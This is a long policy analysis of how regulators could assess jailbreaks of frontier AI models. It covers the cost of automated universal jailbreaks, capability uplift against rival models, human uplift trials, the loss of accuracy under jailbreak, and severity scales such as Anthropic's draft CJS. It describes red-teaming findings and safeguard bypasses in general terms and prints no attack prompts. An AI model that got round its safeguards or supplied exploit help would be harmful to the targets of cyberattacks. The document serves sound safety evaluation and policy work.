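FAR.AI measures effort in dollars, which makes models easier to compare. In July 2026 it ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost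 more than $14,000.

NHTSA tried to make this kind of comparison with other manufacturers for ARC's inflators, but this one was fairer because every model faced the same attacks. It also came from an organisation that made none of the models. The results were published four weeks after Fable 5 returned and suggest that it had some of the best safeguards available.

The prices probably overstate what a skilled attacker would pay, as FAR.AI acknowledges. FAR.AI assumed an attacker with little expertise running the tools, and on some models expert work increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A foreign intelligence service, one of the government's stated worries in June, could easily afford $14,000 and would not be limited to FAR.AI's toolkit.

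OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That figure shows that the company tried hard, but it is difficult to tell from it how much computing an outsider would need, since a better search method might get the same result with a fraction of the GPU-hours.

### Models released since September

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the first days of September 2026, and neither summed up its tests by saying whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak.

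Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September. Critical is the highest level on the company's draft severity scale, which counts breadth as only one of several factors. A universal jailbreak could fall short of critical if it gave attackers little they did not already have. This statement is probably more relevant to danger than the old one. A regulator cannot tell from the two statements whether Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, though Franco's automated attacks suggest that it might be.

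For GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations. It gave them more information than ordinary users get, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit and leave the model competent enough to do the work. None of the four found one.

OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company says it has since added mitigations. The searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outside attacker would find the same weaknesses harder to discover. Still, OpenAI and the outside firms tested the same model before launch, and a regulator who heard only from the outside firms would have thought there was nothing to fix.

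### The jailbreak that nobody else could test

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator said he had an undisclosed universal jailbreak for all leading models. Anthropic had disputed his claim about Fable 5 in June.

UK AISI's record makes it quite believable that each of those models had a universal jailbreak. It is harder to believe that one technique worked on all of them, because FAR.AI found large differences between their safeguards that same month. FAR.AI's failure to break the two strongest models does not refute Pliny's claim, however, since he might know a technique that FAR.AI's toolkit did not include.

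In this claim, "universal" refers to the number of models as well as the number of requests. A trick that only made every leading chatbot swear would not concern a regulator. The claim is alarming only if the technique also unlocked a wide range of dangerous help on each model.

Pliny's secrecy may have kept the technique from criminals, but it also left outsiders unable to confirm or refute his claims. The June episode is a reason for caution. SecurityWeek's Kovacs reports that Anthropic disputed that Fable 5 had written all of his examples, and that its review of the model's recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic was judging its own product, but unlike Pliny's followers and the government, it had records that could show which model wrote an answer.

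A regulator could have tested the July claim without asking Pliny to publish anything. CAISI could have written 40 prohibited requests on several subjects that he had never seen and invited him to run them on each model he had named. The developers could have confirmed from their records which model produced each answer, and specialists could have judged the results. If the technique had worked on 35 of the 40 requests for every model, the regulator would have had strong evidence for the claim within days.

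He might well have refused to demonstrate the technique, because developers can see the prompts people send to their models and could have used his to block it. A regulator could have offered him payment or legal protection in exchange for a demonstration. If he still declined, officials would have had something like a car owner's complaint to NHTSA, which is a good reason to investigate but not a basis for an order. Acting on his claim alone would have meant withdrawing every leading model.

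### Does a jailbreak have to be universal to justify withdrawal?

There is a good case for requiring universality, because almost every model has narrow jailbreaks and the requirement would stop a regulator from withdrawing models over routine findings. Developers can often fix a narrow jailbreak by blocking one behaviour, as Anthropic did with Amazon's technique. Some kinds of harm also need sustained help, which only a fairly broad jailbreak would provide. OpenAI worries less about a single answer on biological weapons getting past one layer of its safeguards, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

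This argument is much weaker for cybersecurity, where one output can be enough for an attack. A jailbreak that only made a model find unknown, exploitable flaws in one widely used operating system would be narrow under Anthropic's definition, but an attacker might need nothing else. Similarly, a pitman arm in a Cadillac could fail in only one way, but when it did, the driver could not steer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both count some narrow jailbreaks as serious in their own policies, so a regulator that insisted on universality would be more lenient than they are. OpenAI's security planning for GPT-6 Astra gives priority to reusable attacks but also covers "task-specific failures" that enable an important step towards severe harm. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a critical new flaw in widely deployed software, even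 if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

A universal jailbreak should not be enough to justify withdrawing a model either. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June, two months after UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic cited GPT-5.5 as a comparison when arguing that Amazon's findings were unremarkable. Officials evidently thought a less capable model with a universal jailbreak was less dangerous than Mythos with a narrow one.

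A broad jailbreak may also damage the model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

A regulator can still use universality to decide what else a report has to prove. If independent testers confirm that a jailbreak works on a wide range of unseen requests and that the model stays competent, the regulator can reasonably infer that attackers can reach the model's most dangerous abilities. The researchers should not have to extract each one, which would itself be risky, and the regulator can rely on tests of what the model does without safeguards. A narrow jailbreak doesn't support that inference, so researchers who report one should have to show the severe output itself. Amazon's demonstration on known and planted flaws did not do that.

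## What does the jailbreak add to what attackers already have?

A single severe output can make a narrow jailbreak dangerous, but only if the attacker could not easily have got the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic relied heavily on this point in June, but according to Herrera and Nolan, officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

The two sides disagreed about capability uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the jailbroken model than without it. Measuring uplift requires both results, and a demonstration of the jailbroken model provides only the first. The second depends on the baseline, meaning the tools, models and information the person already has.

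### One jailbreak, five baselines

Suppose testers collect 40 unpublished software flaws, and an attacker with a jailbroken model finds 30 of them in a week. The table gives invented results for the same attacker working for a week without the jailbreak.

| What the attacker relies on instead | Flaws found | Uplift from the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge, without AI or the internet | 2 | 28 |
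| Search engines and ordinary security tools | 8 | 22 |
| The best open-weight model | 18 | 12 |
| The best public model from another company | 28 | 2 |
| The same model with its safeguards working | 0 | 30 |

An official could accurately report an uplift of 30 flaws, and the developer could accurately report an uplift of two.

Comparing the jailbroken model with the same model behind working safeguards shows whether the jailbreak has any effect. A developer needs to know that before repairing the safeguards, but the comparison doesn't measure danger, because the blocked answer might be on Wikipedia. Comparing the jailbroken model with search engines and ordinary tools shows what AI adds in general, and comparing it with rival models shows what this particular model adds to the current market. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should be listed separately because no regulator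 can recall copies already downloaded.

Testers also need to compare which flaws each model finds, because similar totals can include different flaws. If the jailbroken model finds 30 flaws and the rival finds 28, but only 20 are the same, the jailbreak has given the attacker ten flaws that the rival would have missed.

Even the last row of the table is complicated for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that are blocked on Fable 5 and may provide some of the same help. Amazon's researchers also tried their original request on an Opus model, and Moussouris's account for Luta Security mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Opus did review the code, the jailbreak mainly changed which Anthropic model reviewed it.

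Uplift also depends on the attacker. A novice may gain a lot from an explanation that a professional would find in a textbook. An intelligence service already has skilled people and good tools, so it gains only from a model that finds things its experts would miss or does their work much faster. In June, officials worried about foreign military intelligence, so the ordinary capabilities in Amazon's report are less relevant to their fear than Mythos's most advanced ones.

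### Which other models could do the same?

Anthropic published its own comparison on 30 June. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. It also reported that eight models had produced the same demonstration as the one piece of exploit code. They included GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

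The security professionals who signed the open letter had made a similar claim two weeks earlier. Kahn reports that they named several models that could review code the same way. They were speaking from general experience, whereas Anthropic had tested the models on the material in the report.

If Anthropic's results are right, these outputs gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't have got from rival models. Nobody else has published a check of those results. CAISI does not appear to have released its own account, and the opinion Anthropic attributes to it is about how strong the safeguards were, not what other models could find.

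Amazon has said even less. A spokesperson told Axios that the company does not share details of its discussions with governments. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams often use these programs to understand what they need to repair. Nobody in these accounts claims that only Fable 5 could write them. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

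Anthropic also left out how often each model succeeded. A model that finds a flaw in 95% of runs is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it in 5%, though both can "identify" it. With the weaker model, the attacker would need about 45 runs on each program for a 90% chance of finding its flaw. Searching 1,000 programs would then take 45,000 runs instead of 1,000, and the attacker would have many more wrong answers to sort through. A jailbreak can therefore provide uplift by reducing the work an attack takes, even if other models could eventually find the same flaws.

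A larger problem is that the flaws were easy to find. Anthropic had called them "relatively simple" on 12 June. Because many models can find them, they cannot show whether jailbroken Fable 5 is better than the others. The retest was good evidence that Amazon's outputs were unremarkable, but weak evidence about what the same technique would produce on harder code.

The models do perform differently on harder tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports the results of a joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published in July of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next open-weight model. One test asked models to develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none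 of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20, or 49%. By the rule of three, Kimi K3's true rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7%, which is far below the closed models' rate.

A jailbreak that got such exploits out of Fable 5 would have given attackers something that no open-weight model could offer at the time. Testers could have checked for this directly. They would need a set of difficult, unpublished flaws and three results: the number that Mythos 5 finds without cybersecurity safeguards (*M*), the number that the best rival finds (*B*), and the number that jailbroken Fable 5 finds (*J*). The share of Mythos's advantage that the jailbreak releases is then:

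(*J* − *B*) / (*M* − *B*)

Suppose Mythos 5 finds 60 flaws and the best rival finds 20, an advantage of 40. If jailbroken Fable 5 finds 24, the jailbreak has given attackers a tenth of that advantage, and Anthropic's account is largely supported. If it finds 56, the jailbreak has given them nine-tenths, and the officials were right to be alarmed. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not describe a test of this kind.

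### The same flaw in 2021 and today

The baseline also changes over time. In a July 2026 post on its safeguards, Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j, which a vast amount of business software used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and set off a worldwide rush to repair it.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The attacker gets a way into systems around the world that nobody knows how to defend, so the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken model produces the same output today, the attacker gains nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

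A jailbreak report needs to state when it assessed what attackers could do without the jailbreak. The advantage a jailbreak gave attackers in June may have disappeared by September, so a regulator who withdrew a model in June would have to repeat the comparison before deciding whether to keep it off the market.

A falling uplift is often less reassuring than the example suggests. Publicity about Log4Shell helped defenders as well as attackers, so most careful organisations had repaired the flaw by the time everyone could find it, and the danger fell along with the uplift. When a rival company releases a model that can find unknown flaws, the baseline rises just as much and uplift over other models falls, but the danger does not fall because nobody has repaired the flaws.

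Anthropic's safeguards also use a baseline that changes as other models improve. It says that Fable 5's classifiers should block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It puts flaws that other tools can already find in a lower-risk category, because defenders benefit from finding and repairing them. A request can therefore move from the high-uplift category to the lower-risk one when a competitor releases a better model.

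Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. The piece of exploit code in Amazon's report therefore seems to belong to a more serious category than the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" Anthropic had described in June. But the code could still give attackers nothing new, since eight other models wrote the same thing.

### Measuring uplift with people

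Tests of a model alone don't measure how well a person can use it. An attacker may ask poor questions, believe a wrong answer, or fail at a step that no chatbot can perform. Researchers can measure the effect on people with a randomised controlled trial, as doctors do when testing drugs. They recruit people with similar skills, randomly assign them to work with or without an AI model, and give everyone the same tasks and time. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so the researchers can attribute a large difference in results to the model.

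The largest such trial in biology ran in a laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

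Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The classifiers were off, so the AI group had roughly the access that successfully jailbreaking them would provide, and this access did not measurably help the group finish.

However, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few did that the results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the internet group. There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the internet group, and participants with AI got further through nearly every intermediate step. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

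Models of about the same generation helped novices considerably with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a scientific background each worked under only one of those conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They were also more accurate than experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

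The two studies measured different things. Making a virus takes manual skill and much practice as well as correct answers, so a regulator who read only the computer study would probably overestimate how much a biology jailbreak helps attackers. Computer tests are a better guide to how much a cybersecurity jailbreak helps, because cyberattacks don't require laboratory work.

In the computer study, 89.6% of participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. For those models and questions, a jailbreak would have added little to what a user could get by asking.

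UK AISI commissioned a trial of this kind for cyberattacks, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges. The trial studied people less skilled than expert hackers, because experts are few and governments know less about how AI might help everyone else. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

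That result was out of date within months. On 25 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which compared human participants with AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision). Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

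The difference may come partly from how much the user has to do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live hacking contest, found that novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks, while people with more AI experience gave the assistant better technical detail. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. An agent needs fewer instructions, so the user's lack of skill matters less. A jailbreak may therefore add little for a novice if it works only for single questions, but a lot if it lets an agent complete a whole attack.

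Human trials are too slow and too imprecise to settle a dispute like the one in June. In the biology trial, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. That trial also compared AI with the internet, but a regulator considering one model needs to compare it with rival models, and the difference between models is likely to be smaller. For example, 20% of attackers might succeed with the best rival model and 25% with the jailbroken one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group, more than fourteen times as many as the biology trial had.

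Developers and governments could still run human trials before release, using the model without its safeguards. The results would show roughly how much help an attacker could get if the safeguards failed completely. A regulator who later received a jailbreak report would then only need to find out how much of that help the jailbreak makes available, which testers can measure in days.

### Does a jailbroken model work as well?

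A jailbreak can make a model less capable, which reduces the uplift attackers get from it. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the "jailbreak tax". They measure it as the fraction of the unrestricted model's accuracy that is lost, counting only cases where the jailbreak gets an answer. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but gets 60% right when jailbroken, it has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so the tax is 25%.

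The large losses that researchers found in 2025 seem to have shrunk as models improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks to make a model less competent. They all work at Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in exaggerating this point.

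The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In an early experiment with an agentic task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A cyberattack is more like that task than a set of multiple-choice questions, so the 7.7% figure probably understates the loss in a long attack. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Fable 5.

Whether a loss matters depends on how far the model was ahead of its best rival. Suppose an unrestricted model completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks and the best rival completes 60%. A tax of 7.7% lowers the first model's success rate to about 74%, still well ahead. A tax of 25% removes the advantage, and with a tax of 40% the attacker would do better with the rival. In general, a jailbreak provides no uplift in success rate once the tax reaches 1 − *B*/*M*, where *B* is the rival's success rate and *M*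 is the unrestricted model's.

Amazon's technique probably reduced Fable 5's ability very little. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to reduce a model's ability more when they added more text to the question, and Amazon's researchers only asked the model to fix some code. The limited results in their report are therefore more likely to be due to easy test material or a narrow technique than to a weakened model.

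### When each release excuses the next

If the baseline is the best rival model, small increases in what attackers can do can add up without the regulator ever acting. Suppose a regulator acts only if a jailbreak lets attackers find at least ten more flaws than the best rival model would, and each new model finds eight more than the last. After five releases, attackers can find 40 more flaws than they could at the start, but no release has met the regulator's threshold.

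On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". That is a good reason to treat Fable 5 like the other models, but it does not establish that the other models' risks were acceptable. NHTSA compared ARC's inflators with other manufacturers' products, but if all inflators had burst as often as ARC's, drivers would have been in more danger.

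How much a jailbreak adds also depends on how well rival models are protected. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of jailbreaking varied more than a hundredfold between models. If one capable model is cheap to jailbreak, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds little to what attackers already have. A developer that neglected its safeguards would therefore make other developers' failures look harmless. But this applies only to tasks that the cheaply jailbroken model can do. Spending $24 to jailbreak a model that is mediocre at hacking does not give an attacker access to one that is excellent at it.

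Officials used Mythos's abilities as a fixed bar, which avoided the moving baseline. This stops risk from gradually rising, but attackers do not gain a model's extraordinary abilities from a jailbreak that releases only its ordinary ones.

One argument against withdrawing a model is that it prevents little if attackers can switch to another. Moussouris argued that the controls did "nothing to impede attackers", because the United States could not apply them to foreign and open-weight models. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, made a similar point, telling Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine".

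This reply is persuasive against withdrawing a single model, but it does not show that the shared risk is tolerable. If five companies sell models that give attackers the same dangerous help, a regulator gains little by withdrawing one but might still have good reason to require better safeguards from all five. Jassy's concern about every leading model suggested a measure like this, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

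A regulator could make two comparisons. To decide whether to withdraw a model, it should compare the jailbroken model with everything attackers would still have the day after the withdrawal, including rival models they could easily jailbreak. To see whether risk is rising across the industry, it should also compare new models with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2026, and keep that date for several years. If a model adds little to what attackers would still have but a lot to what they had on the fixed date, the regulator would need rules that cover every developer.

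A jailbreak can matter even if it gives attackers only a temporary advantage. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. Kimi K3's results on the V8 test suggest that these models had not caught up on the hardest tasks by late July. If a jailbreak had unlocked Fable 5's ability to do those tasks, withdrawing the model could have given defenders some months to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar help. But withdrawing it over the abilities in Amazon's report gained defenders no time if, as Anthropic found, Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 already had those abilities.

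## How can the severity of a jailbreak be graded?

A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window is more urgent than one that takes a specialist a month to apply, even if both give an attacker the same advantage. A severity scale is meant to combine that advantage, called uplift, with factors such as ease of use in a single rating. Officials and developers may still disagree about the rating, but they can identify which part they dispute.

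Software security has graded the severity of flaws for nearly two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. On 30 June, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing on a similar scale for jailbreaks. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. A few days later, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS).

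In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the scale an "early draft", and no other developer or government was known to have adopted it. Anthropic seems to have used it in its September statement on Fable 5.1.

### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what the attacker gains, and two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm. The table combines the draft with the shorter version of 30 June, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces.

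| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
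| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. An assessor should lower the score if the model produces many outputs and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise. Ease of weaponization concerns a different skill, getting results out of an AI model. It assumes the attacker already knows the technique, since discoverability covers how they would learn it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) places a technique that testers could find with ordinary red-teaming between the extremes on discoverability.

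The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (Informational), however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor can raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when, for example, a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the weakness will take a long time to patch, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

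In Mitchell's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, the highest grade. Help with the kind of attack on a website's database that common tutorials explain gets CJS-0, the lowest.

### What CNAS would measure

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two of them, universality and depth, are the breadth and task-length grades described earlier. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the released material is, from mild or already available capabilities to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It is lowest when one sophisticated team has the technique and highest when someone has published a ready-made prompt.

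"Unlocks" roughly matches capability gain in CJS, and "universality" matches breadth, but "depth" has no axis of its own. An assessor could count depth under breadth, because Anthropic notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack, or under ease of weaponization, which rises when the model does more of the work. Careful assessors might therefore classify depth differently, and some might count it twice.

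CNAS's scheme also applies to any subject, whereas a jailbreak that released help with biological weapons would have no CJS level.

CJS separates access from effort better than CNAS does. If somebody publishes a technique that still takes a skilled user a day of prompting for each target, CJS would score it high on discoverability and low on ease of weaponization. CNAS covers both with a single measure, diffusion, so its rating would depend on whether the assessor considered who could read the technique or who could use it.

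The CNAS scheme has no points or total score. This makes it harder to use in a hurry, because an official faced with high universality and mild unlocks has to decide which matters more. But it also means that three reassuring results can't offset a severe one in a total.

Neither scheme grades a jailbreak on whether anyone is already misusing it. Resilient Cyber makes a related complaint about CVSS and adds that the danger depends on what the jailbroken model can access. A customer-service chatbot and an agent connected to a company's live systems pose very different risks, even if the same prompt jailbreaks both.

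Both schemes also omit the number of models a technique works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a bug bounty for AI models, scores techniques from 0 to 10, with higher scores for those that affect more models and vendors. This makes sense for a bounty, since more companies have something to fix. Under CJS, working on more models could lower a technique's score, because attackers could get the same help from a rival model. A regulator considering whether to withdraw one model should prefer Anthropic's approach, but 0DIN's is better for judging how much trouble the technique could cause across all models.

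### Scoring the June report twice

The scores below are this reference's own and use a simplified version of CJS, in which each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A total of 1 to 4 points is CJS-1, 5 to 8 is CJS-2, 9 to 12 is CJS-3, and 13 to 16 is CJS-4. Anthropic's ranges and cut-offs may differ, so the levels are approximate. Each column shows the scores if one side's account is true.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
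|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 |
| Total | Scoring stops at zero | 12 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 |

Anthropic says the bypass produced no capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. David Sacks says it gave access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, which would deserve a 4. The officials do not appear to have published anything that would let an outsider check Sacks's account.

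The breadth scores are based on the same two descriptions. Anthropic saw one behaviour that worked on several flaws, while Sacks's wording suggests a general way to bypass the safeguards. The lower score for ease of weaponization relies on Moussouris's account of a long manual process, and the higher one assumes that Fable 5 wrote usable exploit code with little help.

Discoverability has the same score in both columns because the parties did not argue about it. The table uses the midpoint between 0, because Amazon was a trusted reporter and kept the technique confidential, and 4, because the technique was a rewording that any programmer might type by accident.

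The rewording was public by 16 June. Willison (2026), a software developer, repeated Moussouris's description of it on his blog and agreed with her that the alarm was absurd. Under CJS, this publicity would raise discoverability to 4 and the government's total to 14, which is CJS-4. Critics of the export controls would therefore have raised the jailbreak's official severity by explaining publicly why it was harmless. There is some sense in this, because a dangerous technique becomes more dangerous when it is widely known, but it shows how much the total depends on the capability gain being real.

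The disagreement over capability gain matters most. Replacing the government's score on that axis with Anthropic's 0 lowers the jailbreak to CJS-0. Replacing the government's score for either breadth or ease of weaponization with Anthropic's 1 lowers the total to 10, which is still CJS-3, and replacing both lowers it to 8, or CJS-2. If all of Anthropic's scores are used instead, no change on the other three axes alters the CJS-0 result.

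Capability gain is therefore the fact to establish first, and even a small error in it can change the grade. Anthropic's retest did not settle whether Fable 5 found the flaws much more reliably than the weaker models did. If it did, an assessor could fairly score capability gain as 1, for saving attackers some work. Anthropic's column would then total 5, and the jailbreak would go from CJS-0 to CJS-2. With different cut-offs it might be CJS-1, but it would no longer be informational.

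A government assessor could also raise the level, because the slow repair fits Anthropic's example of a weakness that takes a long time to patch. Moussouris argued against the controls by predicting that any fix would hurt defenders, but that prediction would be another reason to raise the level. It is unclear whether an assessor can raise a level after the scoring has stopped at zero. If they can, the zero rule gives a developer much less protection than it seems to.

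### When adding up the points misleads

Adding scores from different axes may look arbitrary, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is roughly the product of four quantities: the harm from one use (*g*), the number of things it works on (*b*), the share of attackers able to use it (*w*) and the chance that they get hold of it (*d*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

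log(*g* × *b* × *w* × *d*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *w* + log *d*

If each point on an axis multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, adding points is the right way to combine them and produces the exponential scale that Anthropic wants. The zero rule also makes sense, because the product is zero if the harm is zero. A breadth score of 0, however, means the technique works on one vulnerability rather than none, so the scoring can continue.

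This scoring works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis. In the simplified version, one level covers four points. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, a single point multiplies the risk by 5^(1/4), or about 1.5, and raising capability gain from 1 to 4 multiplies it by only 5^(3/4), or about 3.3. That seems too low, because a 1 means slight help to an attacker, while a 4 means making experts much faster, with severe consequences.

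Adding the scores can put jailbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose a jailbreak reveals a single unknown flaw in a widely used operating system. If it works only on that flaw, needs skilled prompting, and is known to one trusted research team, it might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, or CJS-2. A public prompt that works immediately on dozens of tasks but saves an attacker only a little time on each scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, or CJS-4.

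Anthropic partly addressed this problem by letting assessors raise a level because of a single severe output. A sensible assessor would therefore raise the operating-system jailbreak from CJS-2, but could not lower the public prompt from CJS-4, because the rules allow no reductions. The scale would then rank the public prompt, a modest nuisance, as high as the worst jailbreaks or higher. Giving capability gain more points than the other axes would reduce the problem without relying on assessors' discretion.

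### Would two assessors agree?

Small differences of opinion on each axis can easily add up to a different level. Suppose a jailbreak's correct scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2, which total 10 and make it CJS-3 in the simplified version. Two assessors score it independently, and on each axis each assessor is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right, or one point too high. Each will arrive at CJS-3 about 75% of the time, and the two will give different levels about 40% of the time.

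The effect is worst where capability gain is close to zero. If a public technique is as broad and easy as possible, an assessor who thinks it adds nothing to existing tools will rate it CJS-0, the bottom of the scale. Another who thinks it adds a little will give it one more point, for a total of 13, and rate it CJS-4, the top of the scale.

Assessors may also disagree about which axis a fact belongs to. For example, if the manual work in Amazon's test required knowledge of hacking, it should lower capability gain, because the attacker supplied the expertise. If the work mostly involved coaxing the model, it should lower ease of weaponization. Someone who reads only that the process was "multistep and manual" might lower both.

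Written examples help with this, and Anthropic included several in an appendix, but it is better to tie the score to something an assessor can observe. *CyberDualEval* (2026) uses four levels to grade the programs a model writes, based on what they enable and how much work remains before an attacker could do harm. One program might only crash its target, which proves a flaw exists but leaves the attacker with major research to do. Another might give limited access to a victim's data or internal network and need only some further engineering. The difficulty of writing the program does not affect the grade. This scale would have been useful in June, because the public accounts do not make clear which of these two kinds of program the disputed exploit code resembled.

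Automated graders can also help if people check them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of AI evaluators calibrated against human judgements. It also separates "enablement", roughly whether an answer helps someone do harm, from "legitimization", roughly whether it makes the harm seem acceptable. This distinction matters to a regulator because an offensive essay in favour of hacking does not help anybody break into a computer.

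Expert assessors will still disagree, so a regulator should ask at least two of them to score a jailbreak separately and should look at their scores on each axis as well as the final level. In June, assessors could have justified only a range from CJS-0 to CJS-3 or CJS-4. That range is too wide to support an order, but officials would have learned from the axis scores that nearly all of the uncertainty came from one axis, which they could test.

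### Developers as authors of the scale

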